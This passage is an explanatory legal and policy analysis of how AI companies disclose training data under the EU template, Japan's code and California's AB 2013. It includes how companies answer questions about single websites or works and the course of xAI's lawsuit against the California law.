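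Only California requires a company to disclose the number of "data points", but the EU form has size ranges for the **amount of data**. The company's totals, about 9.1 trillion tokens and 450 million images, both fall in the form's middle range. These totals combine all sources, so readers can't see that Newspaper N supplied only about 0.05% of the text. The California figures give a rough idea of that share. But California's statute allows "general ranges" without limiting their width, so a company could arguably reuse the EU's ranges and disclose no more than it does in the EU.

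Only California requires an answer on **personal information** that covers all the data. On the EU form, a company describing a private dataset that isn't publicly known, such as Broker B's, should indicate the nature of the content, for example personal data. The same information is suggested but not required for smaller public datasets. The form has no equivalent for the web crawl, which probably contains far more personal data than the photographs do.

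### The record behind all three documents

The company would do better to keep one internal record with an entry for every dataset. If it wrote each document from scratch, it would have to ask its engineers many of the same questions three times and might get different answers.

| What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Supplier, owner and contract, including what the supplier had the right to license | California's items on sources and licences; choosing the right EU category |
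| Size of each kind of content after filtering, with the unit | EU size ranges and the test for "large" public datasets; California's data points |
| Dates of collection and first use | Collection dates for all three (in Japan, for crawlers); first use for California |
| Each crawler's name and operator, and the opt-outs it obeyed at the time | Japan and the EU |
| Amount of content kept from each domain | The EU domain list |
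| Web address of each page kept | Questions about single works under the Japanese code |
| Personal information, under both the EU and the California definitions | California; EU descriptions of private datasets |
| Cleaning steps and the reasons for them | California; the EU's section on illegal content |
| For synthetic data, the model that made it, any examples given to that model, and the purpose | The model for the EU, the examples for California's definition, the purpose for Japan |
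| Whether the company used the dataset for training, testing or retrieval | Deciding which documents have to cover it |

The company also needs a page, mainly for Japan, on the model's versions, architecture, third-party licences and protective measures. Each dataset's entry should list the model versions that used it. Otherwise the company can't tell what has changed when a new release triggers California's duty, or when an EU update or the yearly Japanese review falls due.

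The list of web addresses sounds like the most expensive part, but it is fairly small. If an average page has 1,000 tokens, the crawl's 6 trillion tokens came from about 6 billion pages. At 80 bytes per address, the list would take up

(6 × 10⁹) × 80 = 4.8 × 10¹¹ bytes,

or 480 gigabytes. The text itself, at about four bytes per token, takes up 24 terabytes, so the addresses add 2%. Making the list searchable would take more space, but not enough to be a serious obstacle for a company that can train such a model.

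Timing is a bigger problem than storage. The EU list depends on how much content the company kept from each domain, which it knows only after filtering. If it doesn't save those figures at that point, it may have to filter the whole crawl again later, which is impossible if it has deleted the raw copy.

### Answers that don't carry over

A company might reasonably write the EU summary first, since its form is the most structured, and adapt it for the other two. The adapted versions could leave out data used only to validate the model, which the Japanese and California rules both cover, and the kinds of data used in RAG, which the Japanese code covers.

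A company can't safely reuse its EU size figures in California either. It can leave constantly changing datasets, such as users' chats, out of its EU total, but California requires an estimate for them. The EU's one-word answer on licensed data would also fail in California, because it gives no source, amount or date.

Synthetic data is especially easy to misreport for image models. Suppose the company had used an AI model to write captions for its 400 million crawled images. The EU form treats text descriptions of images as enriching existing data, so the company wouldn't report them as synthetic. The Japanese code has no such exclusion, so a company that reused its EU answer in Japan could wrongly deny using synthetic data. In California, the company would at least report the captions under processing, even if they don't meet the statute's definition of synthetic data generation.

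Adapting the California page for the EU is risky where California and EU law use similar words differently. California's exclusion for lawfully public information might cover Broker B's photographs, but EU law has no general exception for data that people have made public, so an answer based on that exclusion would be wrong in the EU summary.

Finally, explaining an omission in Japan doesn't excuse the company from a disclosure required elsewhere. If the company says in Japan that its contract forbids it to name Broker B, but names the broker on its California page, Japanese readers can easily find the name and will have good reason to doubt the company's other explanations. The company should compare all three drafts before publishing any of them.

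## How to answer a question about one website or work

Principles 2 and 3 of the Japanese code let outsiders ask a company whether a particular web address was in its training data. Many rights holders want this information, which the public documents rarely provide. However, companies can decline to answer, and Google has done so.

### Who can ask, and on what terms

Principle 2 is for legal disputes, and Principle 3 is for people worried about something they have generated. The conditions below come from the Cabinet Office's English translation of the code.

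| | Principle 2 | Principle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Someone who is in legal proceedings, or preparing them, to protect their rights in a creative work or program; or their lawyer | Someone who generated content with the company's system |
| What they supply | Reasons showing that they qualify, a web address, and their grounds for asking about it | The output, the prompt, the address of similar content, and their grounds for asking about it |
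| What they promise | To use the answer only for the purpose they state | The same, and not to use it in litigation, mediation or other dispute resolution |
| What the company answers | Whether its training or validation data contained the address | The same |

"Legal proceedings" includes mediation as well as lawsuits. The creative works include films, music, manga, photographs, games and anything else made of text, images or sound, so a newspaper article qualifies. The secretariat added this list after the public consultation to make clear that Principle 2 is about intellectual property, so someone whose only worry is privacy can't rely on it.

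A rights holder can ask before suing, but must give the company reasonable grounds to believe that they are preparing to sue. The code doesn't specify what proof is needed. A lawyer's letter should be enough. An illustrator without a lawyer could describe the claim she intends to bring and attach the picture she objects to.

The company's answer covers data it crawled, data it got from others and synthetic data, but only as far as it can "easily" access and check the information. The company decides what is easy. A company with a searchable index of addresses can check one in seconds, while a company with the same addresses in an unsorted archive could reasonably call the search difficult. This is a weakness in the design because it gives a company that wants to avoid answering a reason not to build an index.

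A company that runs a service on someone else's model may be unable to answer, in which case it names the model's developer. (The English translation refers here to "the requesting party", but 春夏冬's account of the Japanese text makes clear that this means the company that received the question.) The requester then has to ask the developer, which may not have accepted the code.

The code sets no deadline but expects a prompt answer within a reasonable period. Companies may charge a fee or limit the number of requests to prevent abuse, but not in a way that makes people give up. A 1,000 yen fee would probably be acceptable, while 100,000 yen would put off most illustrators. The code encourages companies to publish their policy on handling requests.

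### A creator's request

In the code's example of a Principle 2 request, a creator publishes work on website A and then discovers AI-generated content that is identical or similar to it. The creator sends the AI company the address of the page and asks whether it crawled that domain or received the domain's content in someone else's data.

Suppose the creator is an illustrator, and an advertising agency has used the AI-generated picture in a campaign. Her request would contain:

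- the address of the page that shows her drawing
- an explanation that she is preparing a claim against the agency
- both pictures, as her grounds for asking about that page
- the purpose for which she wants the answer, and her promise to use it for nothing else.

If she gives her purpose only as "to negotiate with the agency", she can't use the answer in court without breaking her promise. "To negotiate or bring proceedings over this picture" would cover both uses.

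If the company answers yes, how much that helps her depends on the website. If the domain is her own and holds only forty drawings, the company probably collected the drawing at issue, though it may have discarded it before training. This would help her show that the agency's picture relied on hers, which she has to prove under Japanese law. But if website A is a platform with a million artists, a yes about the domain shows almost nothing about her drawing. She should then ask the company to check the exact page. The principle refers to web addresses, and only the example limits the question to the domain.

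If the company answers no, it may still have trained on a copy of the illustrator's drawing that fans reposted on another site, because it checks only the addresses she supplies. The code states this limit in a footnote so unclear that Okumura, a member of the government's expert panel, asked in August 2026 whether he had understood it. He took it to mean that a creator can ask whether an address is in the data, but not whether the data contains anything resembling the work, and the secretariat confirmed this, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes. So the illustrator should first look for copies, for example with a reverse image search, and include their addresses in her request.

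A requester is less likely to get an answer if she plans to sue the AI company itself. The code lets a company consider its legal strategy when the requester is its opponent, and few lawyers would advise a client to volunteer evidence against itself. Jun Okada, the lawyer on the panel, doubted that companies would answer voluntarily when a dispute was under way or about to start.

The secretariat replied that Principle 2 is also for cases where the defendant is someone else, such as the advertising agency. It added that AI companies in some foreign lawsuits had agreed to disclose data without formal discovery, and that Japan might need legislation if the voluntary approach fell short. The foreign examples are only partly reassuring, because a company that knows a court can order disclosure has good reason to agree to it first, and Japanese companies face much less of that pressure.

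If the company refuses, the code points to two procedures in Japan's Code of Civil Procedure. One party to a lawsuit can send the other written questions, but there is no penalty for ignoring them. A party can also ask the court to order the other to produce documents. This is stronger because, if the other party disobeys, the court can accept the requester's account of what the documents contain.

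### A user's request, and the promise not to litigate

In the code's example for Principle 3, someone generates an image with Service A and then finds a similar image on website B. They send the company that runs Service A the generated image, the prompt, their intended use and the address on website B. They ask whether website B's domain was in the training data.

Suppose a designer has generated a bakery mascot this way. If the answer is yes, she should probably draw a new one. If it's no, the resemblance is more likely to be a coincidence, and coincidental resemblance doesn't infringe copyright in Japan.

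However, she must promise not to use the answer in litigation, mediation or other dispute resolution. If the owner of the similar character later sues her, that promise would cover the company's "no", which could be her best evidence that the mascot wasn't based on that character. She could ask the same question again under Principle 2, but that principle is for people protecting their own rights or legal interests in a work, and it's unclear whether this includes a defendant who only wants to keep using a picture.

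The promise is sensible because, without it, a rights holder could avoid the conditions of Principle 2 by prompting the system to imitate their own work and then asking about the result as a user. Companies would also be more reluctant to reassure customers if every reassurance could be used as evidence. The code sets no penalty for breaking the promise, so a company would have to rely on ordinary contract law, if it applies.

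Eleven Japanese AI firms argued that almost nobody needs Principle 3. In an April 2026 paper, which the Cabinet Office published, they reasoned that a user who notices a similarity can choose not to use the output, and that a user who later gets a warning from a copyright owner can rely on Principle 2. The advice not to use the output is good when a new picture takes ten seconds to generate, but much less helpful once the bakery has printed the mascot on its packaging. The advice would also make people abandon lawful pictures.

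### Which refusals count as an explanation

A company that doesn't follow Principle 2 or 3 has to explain itself, and some reasons are not good enough.

| Reason for refusing | Does it count as an explanation? |
|---|---|
| Answering is technically impossible | Yes, if the company gives the necessary grounds |
| The answer would reveal trade secrets or sensitive safety or security information | Yes, but the company should first consider the request sincerely and consult |
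| The company has no system for answering yet | Not by itself; the company should also state when it expects to have one |
| Answering would cost too much | Hardly, if cost is the only reason |

The first three answers are in the code. The answer on cost comes from the August meeting, where a panel member speaking for start-ups asked whether a small firm could cite a lack of money. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the secretariat replied that it would be difficult to accept cost alone as a reason, because businesses have to meet many social norms that cost money and should earn enough to cover them.

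The secretariat left some room for small firms. It said that if the necessary technology were so expensive that only a few companies could get it, access to it might be practically impossible for the rest, and each firm could judge its own circumstances. A start-up could therefore have a valid reason if no affordable tool can search its data, but not if it just prefers to spend the money elsewhere.

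Yosuke Okada, a panel member and chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, asked whether "technically impossible" covers answers that would make a company lose its technological edge. The secretariat said this was closer to a trade-secret reason. The distinction is useful to rights holders because an engineer can test a claim that something is impossible, and the claim may stop being true as tools improve. A company could call its data a trade secret indefinitely.

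A rights holder who gets a bad explanation can complain to the company or in public, but can't appeal to an official.

### How the first companies answered

According to 春夏冬, the five companies on the official list as updated on 27 October 2026 were ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. Google was the only large foreign AI company among them.

**Google** explained its position for all the generative AI models and services it offers the public in Japan. It stated that a system for disclosing individual addresses "does not reflect current technical reality", and gave three reasons:

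- A model isn't a database of its training data, and doesn't store the original data or its web addresses.
- Google currently has no mechanism for reliably telling outsiders whether a particular address was used in training.
- Disclosure could reveal trade secrets or information related to safety.

Google also pointed to Google-Extended, a robots.txt setting that lets site owners refuse to have their content used for training. This helps with future training, but it doesn't tell an owner what Google has already used. Because Google-Extended isn't a separate crawler, server logs can't show whether Google fetched a page for its search engine, for training or for both. An owner would need Google's own records to find out.

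**ABEJA** declined because it doesn't have the web addresses its training data was crawled from. It added that part of the data is public and invited people to search it themselves.

This could be a valid technical reason, since a company can't search a list it doesn't have. For example, ABEJA may have received a dataset from someone else without the addresses. But the code calls for grounds, and a good explanation would include why the addresses are missing and whether ABEJA will keep them in future. Rights holders can search the public part of the data themselves, as ABEJA invites them to, if ABEJA identifies it precisely, but they can't search the rest.

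SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, accepted both principles for its Sarashina3 models and other products. Rights holders and users can send it web addresses through a form on its website. It will check them and answer "within the range it judges reasonable", depending on what records it has kept. It has published a policy on the scope and timing of its answers.

The word "reasonable" leaves SB Intuitions a lot of discretion, and its policy doesn't prove that people get useful answers. Still, the company's commitment makes it harder for others to argue that no developer of large language models could offer such a service. Google could fairly reply that it has far more data, more models and probably far more people who would ask.

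### Does it matter that models don't store addresses?

Google's first reason is true but doesn't answer the question. Under Principle 2, the company checks whether the data it used contained a given address, which it can do without extracting anything from the model.

For models that fall under the EU rules now, Google very probably has the records it needs to answer such a question, at least for domains. It has to measure how much it scraped from each domain to work out which ones to list in its EU summary. The creator in the code's example asks only about a domain, so Google could answer that kind of question for its newer models from figures that EU law already obliges it to produce.

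Questions about single pages are harder to answer. Storing page addresses costs little, as the earlier calculation showed, but Google's point about reliability is more serious. Suppose thirty websites carry the same newspaper article. Companies usually remove duplicates before training, so Google might keep only the copy from a news portal. If the newspaper then asked whether the article's address on its own site was in the training data, the accurate answer would be no, even though the model had learned from the article. Data from a broker may also come without addresses, and records for older models may be incomplete.

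These problems justify attaching a warning to each answer, but they are a weak reason to refuse to answer. Google could give the newspaper some information without misleading anyone by replying that it found no content from an address in its own crawl, that it can't rule out copies from elsewhere, and that it has no records before a certain date.

Google's statement is therefore a weak explanation under the code. The code allows a company to decline a principle that doesn't fit technical reality, and Google's wording is very close to that. But having "no mechanism" also sounds much like having no system in place. In that case the code expects a timetable, and 春夏冬 notes that Google gave none. Google would have a stronger case if it explained why it couldn't build a mechanism. The code also permits Google's trade-secrets reason, but that reason is more convincing against publishing a full list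 of addresses than against answering a single question from someone who has promised to limit their use of the answer.

### The dispute over whether companies should have to answer

The eleven firms, led by ABEJA's legal team, also objected to Principle 2. They presented their views at a panel hearing on 23 April 2026. Publishers, broadcasters and record companies had submitted papers for the hearing too (AI時代の知的財産権検討会 minutes, 2026).

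The firms argued that Principle 2 goes beyond Japan's existing evidence rules without good reason. They asked whether copyright deserves more protection than other rights, and whether one party holds more of the evidence in training-data disputes than in other disputes. They pointed out that copyright owners already file lawsuits without such disclosures, and warned that revealing specific training data could damage a company's know-how.

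The argument about other rights has some force. A patient who suspects a hospital of negligence also needs information that the other side holds. But that may be a reason to help the patient too. The firms' argument about one-sidedness is weak, because an outsider can inspect a copied handbag or a pirated film but can't see what is in a private training set. Existing lawsuits also don't show how many other people didn't sue because they lacked evidence. The newspapers that have sued over AI search could watch the service summarise their articles, but an illustrator who suspects that a company trained on her portfolio can't observe the use of her work in this way.

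#### Whether the EU has anything similar

The firms also stated that the EU AI Act contains nothing equivalent to Principles 2 and 3, and complained that others had misunderstood this. They are right about the Act, because Article 53 requires companies to publish a summary but not to answer individuals. The AI Office supervises the summaries but doesn't check whether a company used a particular work.

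But the comparison leaves out a recommendation in paragraph 16 of the European Commission's notice accompanying the EU template. The Commission recommends that, when someone with a legitimate interest asks about a domain not listed in the summary, the company tell them whether it scraped protected content from that domain and used it for training. This recommendation is voluntary, like the Japanese code, so it is a fairer comparison for Principle 2 than the Act is.

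The EU recommendation is in some ways more generous than Principle 2. A photographer can ask without preparing legal proceedings or promising anything about how she will use the answer. The answer should also cover whether the company used the content, whereas the creator in Japan's example asks only whether the domain was in the crawl or in data from others.

In other ways, the recommendation offers less. It covers only content the company scraped, so it doesn't help a photographer whose pictures came through a public dataset or a broker. The answer is about the domain rather than a single page. A company that ignores the recommendation doesn't have to publish its reasons, whereas a company that accepts the Japanese code does.

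The recommendation is most valuable for sites that used to be too small to matter. The large firm in the earlier example would leave 1.8 million domains off its list. If one in a hundred of their owners sent a question, the firm would receive 18,000 requests, so a search box on its website would make more sense than answering by hand.

Principle 3 has no clear counterpart in the EU. The designer with the bakery mascot could argue that she has a "legitimate interest", because the Commission says the summary may serve consumers' interests, among others. But the Commission wrote the recommendation mainly for rights holders.

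When a company won't answer, the European Commission encourages mediation and points to Article 8 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights. That article lets a court hearing an infringement claim order people to disclose the origin and distribution of infringing goods or services. The directive predates generative AI and was aimed more at counterfeit goods than at training data, so a rights holder can't be sure that a court would apply it to a list of crawled pages.

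### What a rights holder can do in the United States

AB 2013 gives authors no right to ask about a single work. They can write to the company, but it doesn't have to reply.

Their main route is discovery, which is far more powerful than anything in the Japanese code or the EU recommendation. In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand information that is relevant to the claims and proportionate to the needs of the case, which can include the training data itself. The judge can punish a party that refuses. In the *New York Times*' lawsuit against OpenAI, OpenAI let the newspaper's lawyers search its training data on computers OpenAI controlled.

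Discovery can even produce answers for people who never sued. The 2025 settlement of authors' class action against Anthropic over pirated books included a searchable list of about 480,000 titles, so a novelist could look up her own book. But the list covered books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries, not everything it used for training, and it took a year of expensive litigation to produce.

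The main drawback is that an author normally has to sue first. Her complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and for an American work she generally has to register the copyright before suing. If a company's AB 2013 page names a public dataset, she can search that dataset for her book and use the result in her complaint. The court may let only her lawyers and experts see the company's training data.

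Discovery can also help people outside the United States. A federal statute lets someone who is involved in foreign proceedings, or seriously preparing them, ask an American court to order a person or company in its district to provide evidence. A Japanese publisher that gets no answer from Google under Principle 2 could therefore try a court in California. The judge can refuse or narrow the request, and the publisher would have to pay American lawyers.

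Two American bills would let copyright owners find out whether their works were used in training without first suing for infringement. One of them, California's AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to answer owners who ask. The Assembly passed it in 2025, but it stalled in the state Senate and had not become law by the end of that year.

The TRAIN Act, a federal bill, would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on their work ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the developer to hand over the relevant records. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in November 2024 and again in July 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

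The TRAIN Act's presumption would address the biggest weakness of Principle 2, which is that a company loses little by refusing to answer. A company with poor records would have good reason to improve them, because if it couldn't answer, it could lose the argument over whether it copied the work. It could still argue that the copying was fair use.

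## What may be kept secret, and the lawsuit over California's law

Companies that won't name their training sources often say the information is a trade secret, as Google did in Japan. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. California and US federal law both use this test, and EU and Japanese law use similar ones. A rival that works out the secret on its own may use it, and the owner loses the protection by publishing the secret.

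### When training sources are trade secrets

Only some training sources can be trade secrets. In the invented model with six sources, anyone can download Dataset D for free, and a rival would gain little from learning that the company used it. But the public doesn't know that the company bought photographs from Broker B. A rival that found out could order the same photographs the next day, so the purchase is probably a trade secret if the company has kept it confidential.

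The mix of sources can be a secret even when each source is public. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed by Elon Musk's AI company against AB 2013, argues this at length. Knowing how much text, image and audio data went into a successful model could save a competitor many expensive experiments.

xAI's example of individual sources is less convincing. Every developer of a legal AI model would think of using court websites, it argues, but one that also used Justia (a free legal website) or the Government Publishing Office might gain an advantage. Both are well known, so a competitor would probably find them without help. A private collection of legal briefs, which xAI also mentions, is a much better candidate.

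A company's web crawling is only partly secret. Each site's owner can look for the crawler in their server logs, so no single visit is really secret, but only the company knows the full list of sites and which pages it kept.

Secrecy can also protect a model from sabotage. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, notes that even general information about how a company collects data can help attackers plant manipulated material in its training data. This is a reason for the Japanese code to protect safety and security information as well as trade secrets.

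### How each rule protects secrets

| | Exception for secrets | Who decides what to protect | What the company publishes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese code | Yes, for any item | The company | Its reason for withholding the information |
| EU summary | Only the limits built into the template | The European Commission, in advance and for everyone | Usually a general description |
| AB 2013 | None stated | A court, if someone sues | Not specified |

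If the invented company wants to hide its deal with Broker B, it can withhold the broker's name in Japan if it publishes a reason, and it can leave the name out of its EU summary. In California, it has to give a source or owner even if the deal is confidential.

The Japanese code gives companies the most protection, but readers can't be sure that a claimed secret is real, since no official checks the company's reason. The EU's limits are easier to police because they are the same for everyone, but they don't always match what is actually secret. A company can leave out a licensor's name even if both sides announced the deal in the press, yet it may have to list the domain of a large, little-known website full of useful text that it discovered.

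California's lawmakers chose a "high-level summary" partly to protect secrets, but they left the phrase undefined, so a company can't tell in advance how much it may withhold. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on the safety of the most advanced models, instead lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). A similar clause in AB 2013 would have removed much of the basis for xAI's lawsuit, but companies could also have used it to hide the sources that readers most want to know about.

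### The course of X.AI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In its complaint, it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day, it posted a short disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets.

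On 16 January 2026, xAI asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped Bonta from enforcing the law while the case continued. California opposed the request on 2 February. Judge Jesus Bernal heard arguments on 23 February and refused the injunction on 4 March.

xAI did win one point. California had argued that the company had no standing, meaning that it hadn't suffered or risked the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. According to the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Bernal disagreed because xAI had disclosed only a little, wanted to disclose no more, and faced a state that wouldn't promise to leave it alone.

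xAI appealed on 17 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, where the case is No. 26-1591. In its opening brief of 15 May, it called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom", as reported by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California filed its answer on 15 July, and several groups had filed briefs supporting the state by 22 July. In August, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) still listed the briefing as ongoing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that supports the law, expected a ruling later in the year (CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026)).

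### The claim that California is taking property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair payment. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

xAI argues that its trade secrets include the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them. To show that it protects them, it describes confidentiality agreements, restricted access and security tests. Its main argument is that publishing a trade secret destroys it completely, so AB 2013 amounts to an outright seizure for which California offers no payment.

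xAI also argues that the law fails the balancing test that courts use for less drastic regulation. This test considers the owner's financial loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of what the government did. xAI began developing models in spring 2023, before the bill existed, and says it expected the law to keep protecting its secrets. It adds that the main beneficiaries of disclosure would be its competitors.

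California answered that xAI "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny", even though generative AI is new. The quotation comes from *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which xAI filed in a separate Supreme Court case. California's argument is weak for Grok-1 and Grok-2, which xAI released before Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024. It is much stronger for Grok-3 and Grok-4, because xAI released them in 2025, when it knew it would have to publish something about their training data.

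Bernal didn't decide whether a taking had occurred, because xAI hadn't shown that it had a trade secret. According to PPC Land, he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found that xAI had mostly described the AI industry in general. xAI conceded in its complaint that many companies' datasets overlap, and it didn't allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

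Under this ruling, xAI has to describe its secrets to protect them. But courts regularly let companies file such details under seal, so the judge can read them without making them public.

xAI has a bigger problem, which is that its property claim depends on California demanding more than it has already published. In a footnote to its motion, it says that its short disclosure reveals no trade secrets, but that the state may find it insufficient. If a disclosure like that is enough, xAI loses nothing. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also posted general disclosures, and that if the attorney general accepts those, xAI will probably have to show why complying would cost it more than them.

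### The claim that California is forcing companies to speak

The First Amendment protects the right to stay silent as well as the right to speak, including for companies. How strongly the government must justify a disclosure law depends on which of three tests a court applies. The descriptions below follow *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026).

| Test | What California would have to show | Position in this case |
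|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI wants this test |
| Intermediate scrutiny, or *Central Hudson* | The law directly advances a substantial interest and isn't more extensive than necessary | Bernal applied this test |
| *Zauderer* | The disclosures are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome | California and its allies want this test on appeal |

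Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny, but most disclosure laws survive *Zauderer*, so the outcome may depend on which test the court applies. The two easier tests apply to commercial speech, which courts traditionally define as speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement.

xAI argues that a page about training data doesn't propose a sale, so strict scrutiny applies. It also accuses California of discriminating between viewpoints. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but not, for example, creative-writing models, and a legislative analysis mentioned identifying bias in AI.

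California replies that the law gives consumers facts that help them choose between AI products. Bonta called this "classic commercial speech" in his appeal brief, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

Bernal mostly agreed with California. According to the extracts from his order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he relied on earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that a required disclosure can be commercial speech even if it doesn't propose a sale, as long as it informs people about actual or potential transactions. He rejected the viewpoint argument because the passage about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and nothing in the statute is aimed at controlling models' output.

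He then chose *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two easier tests. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used the other test, *Zauderer*, outside cases about misleading advertising.

Under that test, xAI argued that consumers care about how well a model performs and learn little from knowing what data it was trained on. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. Before relying on a model, for example, someone might want to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. But he left open whether evidence could show that the summaries are of little use, or that the law demands more than it needs to. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but hadn't shown that it was likely to.

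The medical example is reasonable, but it only works if the disclosures are fairly specific. If a company lists its sources as "public websites", a nurse can't tell whether its chatbot was trained on medical journals. Requiring less detail makes California's law easier to defend against the property claim, but it also makes it harder for the state to show that consumers benefit.

xAI has the opposite difficulty. It argues that the same information is nearly useless to consumers and extremely useful to competitors. Both could be true, since engineers can understand details that most people can't. But many of the customers who buy AI models are businesses with engineers of their own.

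### The claim that the law is too vague

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a state law must give people fair notice of what it requires. xAI complains that AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that companies can't tell whether a high-level summary should be "100 words or 100 pages". It also objects to the law's open-ended list of twelve items and to the mismatch between data used to "train" a system and data used in its "development".

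Bernal thought the non-exhaustive list made the phrase "high-level summary" clear enough. He pointed out that xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without difficulty. He left the difference between training and development data for later, when both sides could present evidence about what lawmakers intended and how the industry uses the words.

xAI had also asked whether a company must describe systems that it licenses from others. Bernal declined to answer because xAI hadn't said that it had any such systems. He treated the lawsuit as a challenge to how the law applies to xAI, although xAI's motion had also argued that the law is too vague for anyone to follow. If the Ninth Circuit disagrees with him on this, it may have to consider difficulties that other companies face.

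His reasoning is convincing on the word "dataset", but less so on how much detail the law requires. The list doesn't settle whether a company must answer separately for each dataset, so xAI's question about length was fair. Still, courts don't usually strike down a law just because it's unclear how it applies in some cases.

### What the refusal decided

Bernal decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, and didn't rule that AB 2013 is constitutional. To get a preliminary injunction, xAI also had to show that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. Bernal didn't need to weigh these other requirements because xAI had failed to meet the first.

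California can therefore enforce the law against xAI, and other companies still have to comply. xAI can gather evidence and try again, or go on to a final judgment. It could win the case even if the Ninth Circuit upholds the refusal. The appeal judges may also decide which First Amendment test applies, and lower courts in the western states would have to follow that decision in later cases about AI disclosure.

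### Arguments from outside groups

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a "friend of the court" brief for California, meaning that they aren't parties to the case but want to influence the result. xAI argues that it has no commercial reason to publish this information, and they reply that the same is true of many product warnings. A drug company, for example, doesn't profit from listing dangerous interactions. They also point out that xAI's lawyers compared training data to ingredients when arguing that it was secret, which makes it harder for xAI to reject the comparison with ingredient labels.

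The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports California, although free speech groups often oppose laws that compel speech. It favours a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about products, and argues that AB 2013 doesn't appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

AI researchers filed another brief with CAIDP, warning that undisclosed training data can hide "benchmark contamination" (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026). This happens when a model was trained on the questions used to test it, so its scores are too high. The warning is a good reply to xAI's argument that consumers should rely on test results, although a short summary of training data might not reveal the problem.

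CAIDP also argues that without transparency, outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed data that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. AB 2013 would help only a little, since it doesn't require companies to disclose how thoroughly they cleaned their data.

#### The Oregon case

The fullest arguments for xAI's side come from a case about drug prices. An Oregon law requires drug companies to report pricing information to the state, and the Ninth Circuit upheld it by two votes to one in August 2025. Bernal relied on that ruling when he decided that AB 2013 regulates commercial speech. The drug industry has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the ruling.

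In its brief supporting the industry, xAI argues that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning has no limit, because almost any fact about a company could interest a customer. It says states could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, also criticises the Oregon law and argues that compelled disclosure can violate free speech and property rights.

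xAI is right that "consumers might want to know" is a weak limit on its own. But Bernal didn't treat consumer interest as the end of the matter, since he left open whether AB 2013 requires more than necessary. What a model learned from is also much closer to the product than a banker's working hours are.

Oregon's law protects trade secrets more than AB 2013 does. PYMNTS reports that Oregon can publish a company's trade secrets only if it decides that doing so is in the public interest. In California, companies publish the information themselves, and no official considers whether it is secret. The Ninth Circuit also reasoned that drug companies should expect disclosure rules because their industry is highly regulated, but generative AI was much less regulated in 2023. California could therefore win the speech argument from the Oregon case and still have trouble with xAI's property claim.

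On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court asked the federal government whether to hear the Oregon case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*). If the Court takes the case and rejects the Ninth Circuit's view of commercial speech, Bernal's reasoning will lose much of its support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argues that older Ninth Circuit rulings, including one on mobile phone warnings, would still support California.

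### What would follow if xAI won

If xAI won its property claim, California couldn't make it publish its trade secrets without paying for them. Other companies would still have to show that they had trade secrets. A court could also strike down the whole law. Musser describes how a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients because the law gave companies no way to claim compensation. California could respond by adding a compensation procedure or allowing redactions as SB 53 does.

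A win for xAI on its speech claim would probably do the most damage. AB 2013 would be very hard to save under strict scrutiny, and other companies could use the ruling to avoid the law. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling could also threaten the disclosure rules in SB 53 and in New York's and Illinois's AI laws. If xAI won under intermediate scrutiny instead, California might be able to keep a shorter list of required disclosures that are clearly useful to consumers.

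A win for xAI on **vagueness** would be the easiest for California to fix. The state could define the law's terms and issue a form, as the EU has done. But if the form clearly required companies to name their suppliers, xAI could more easily identify the secrets it stood to lose, which would strengthen its property claim.

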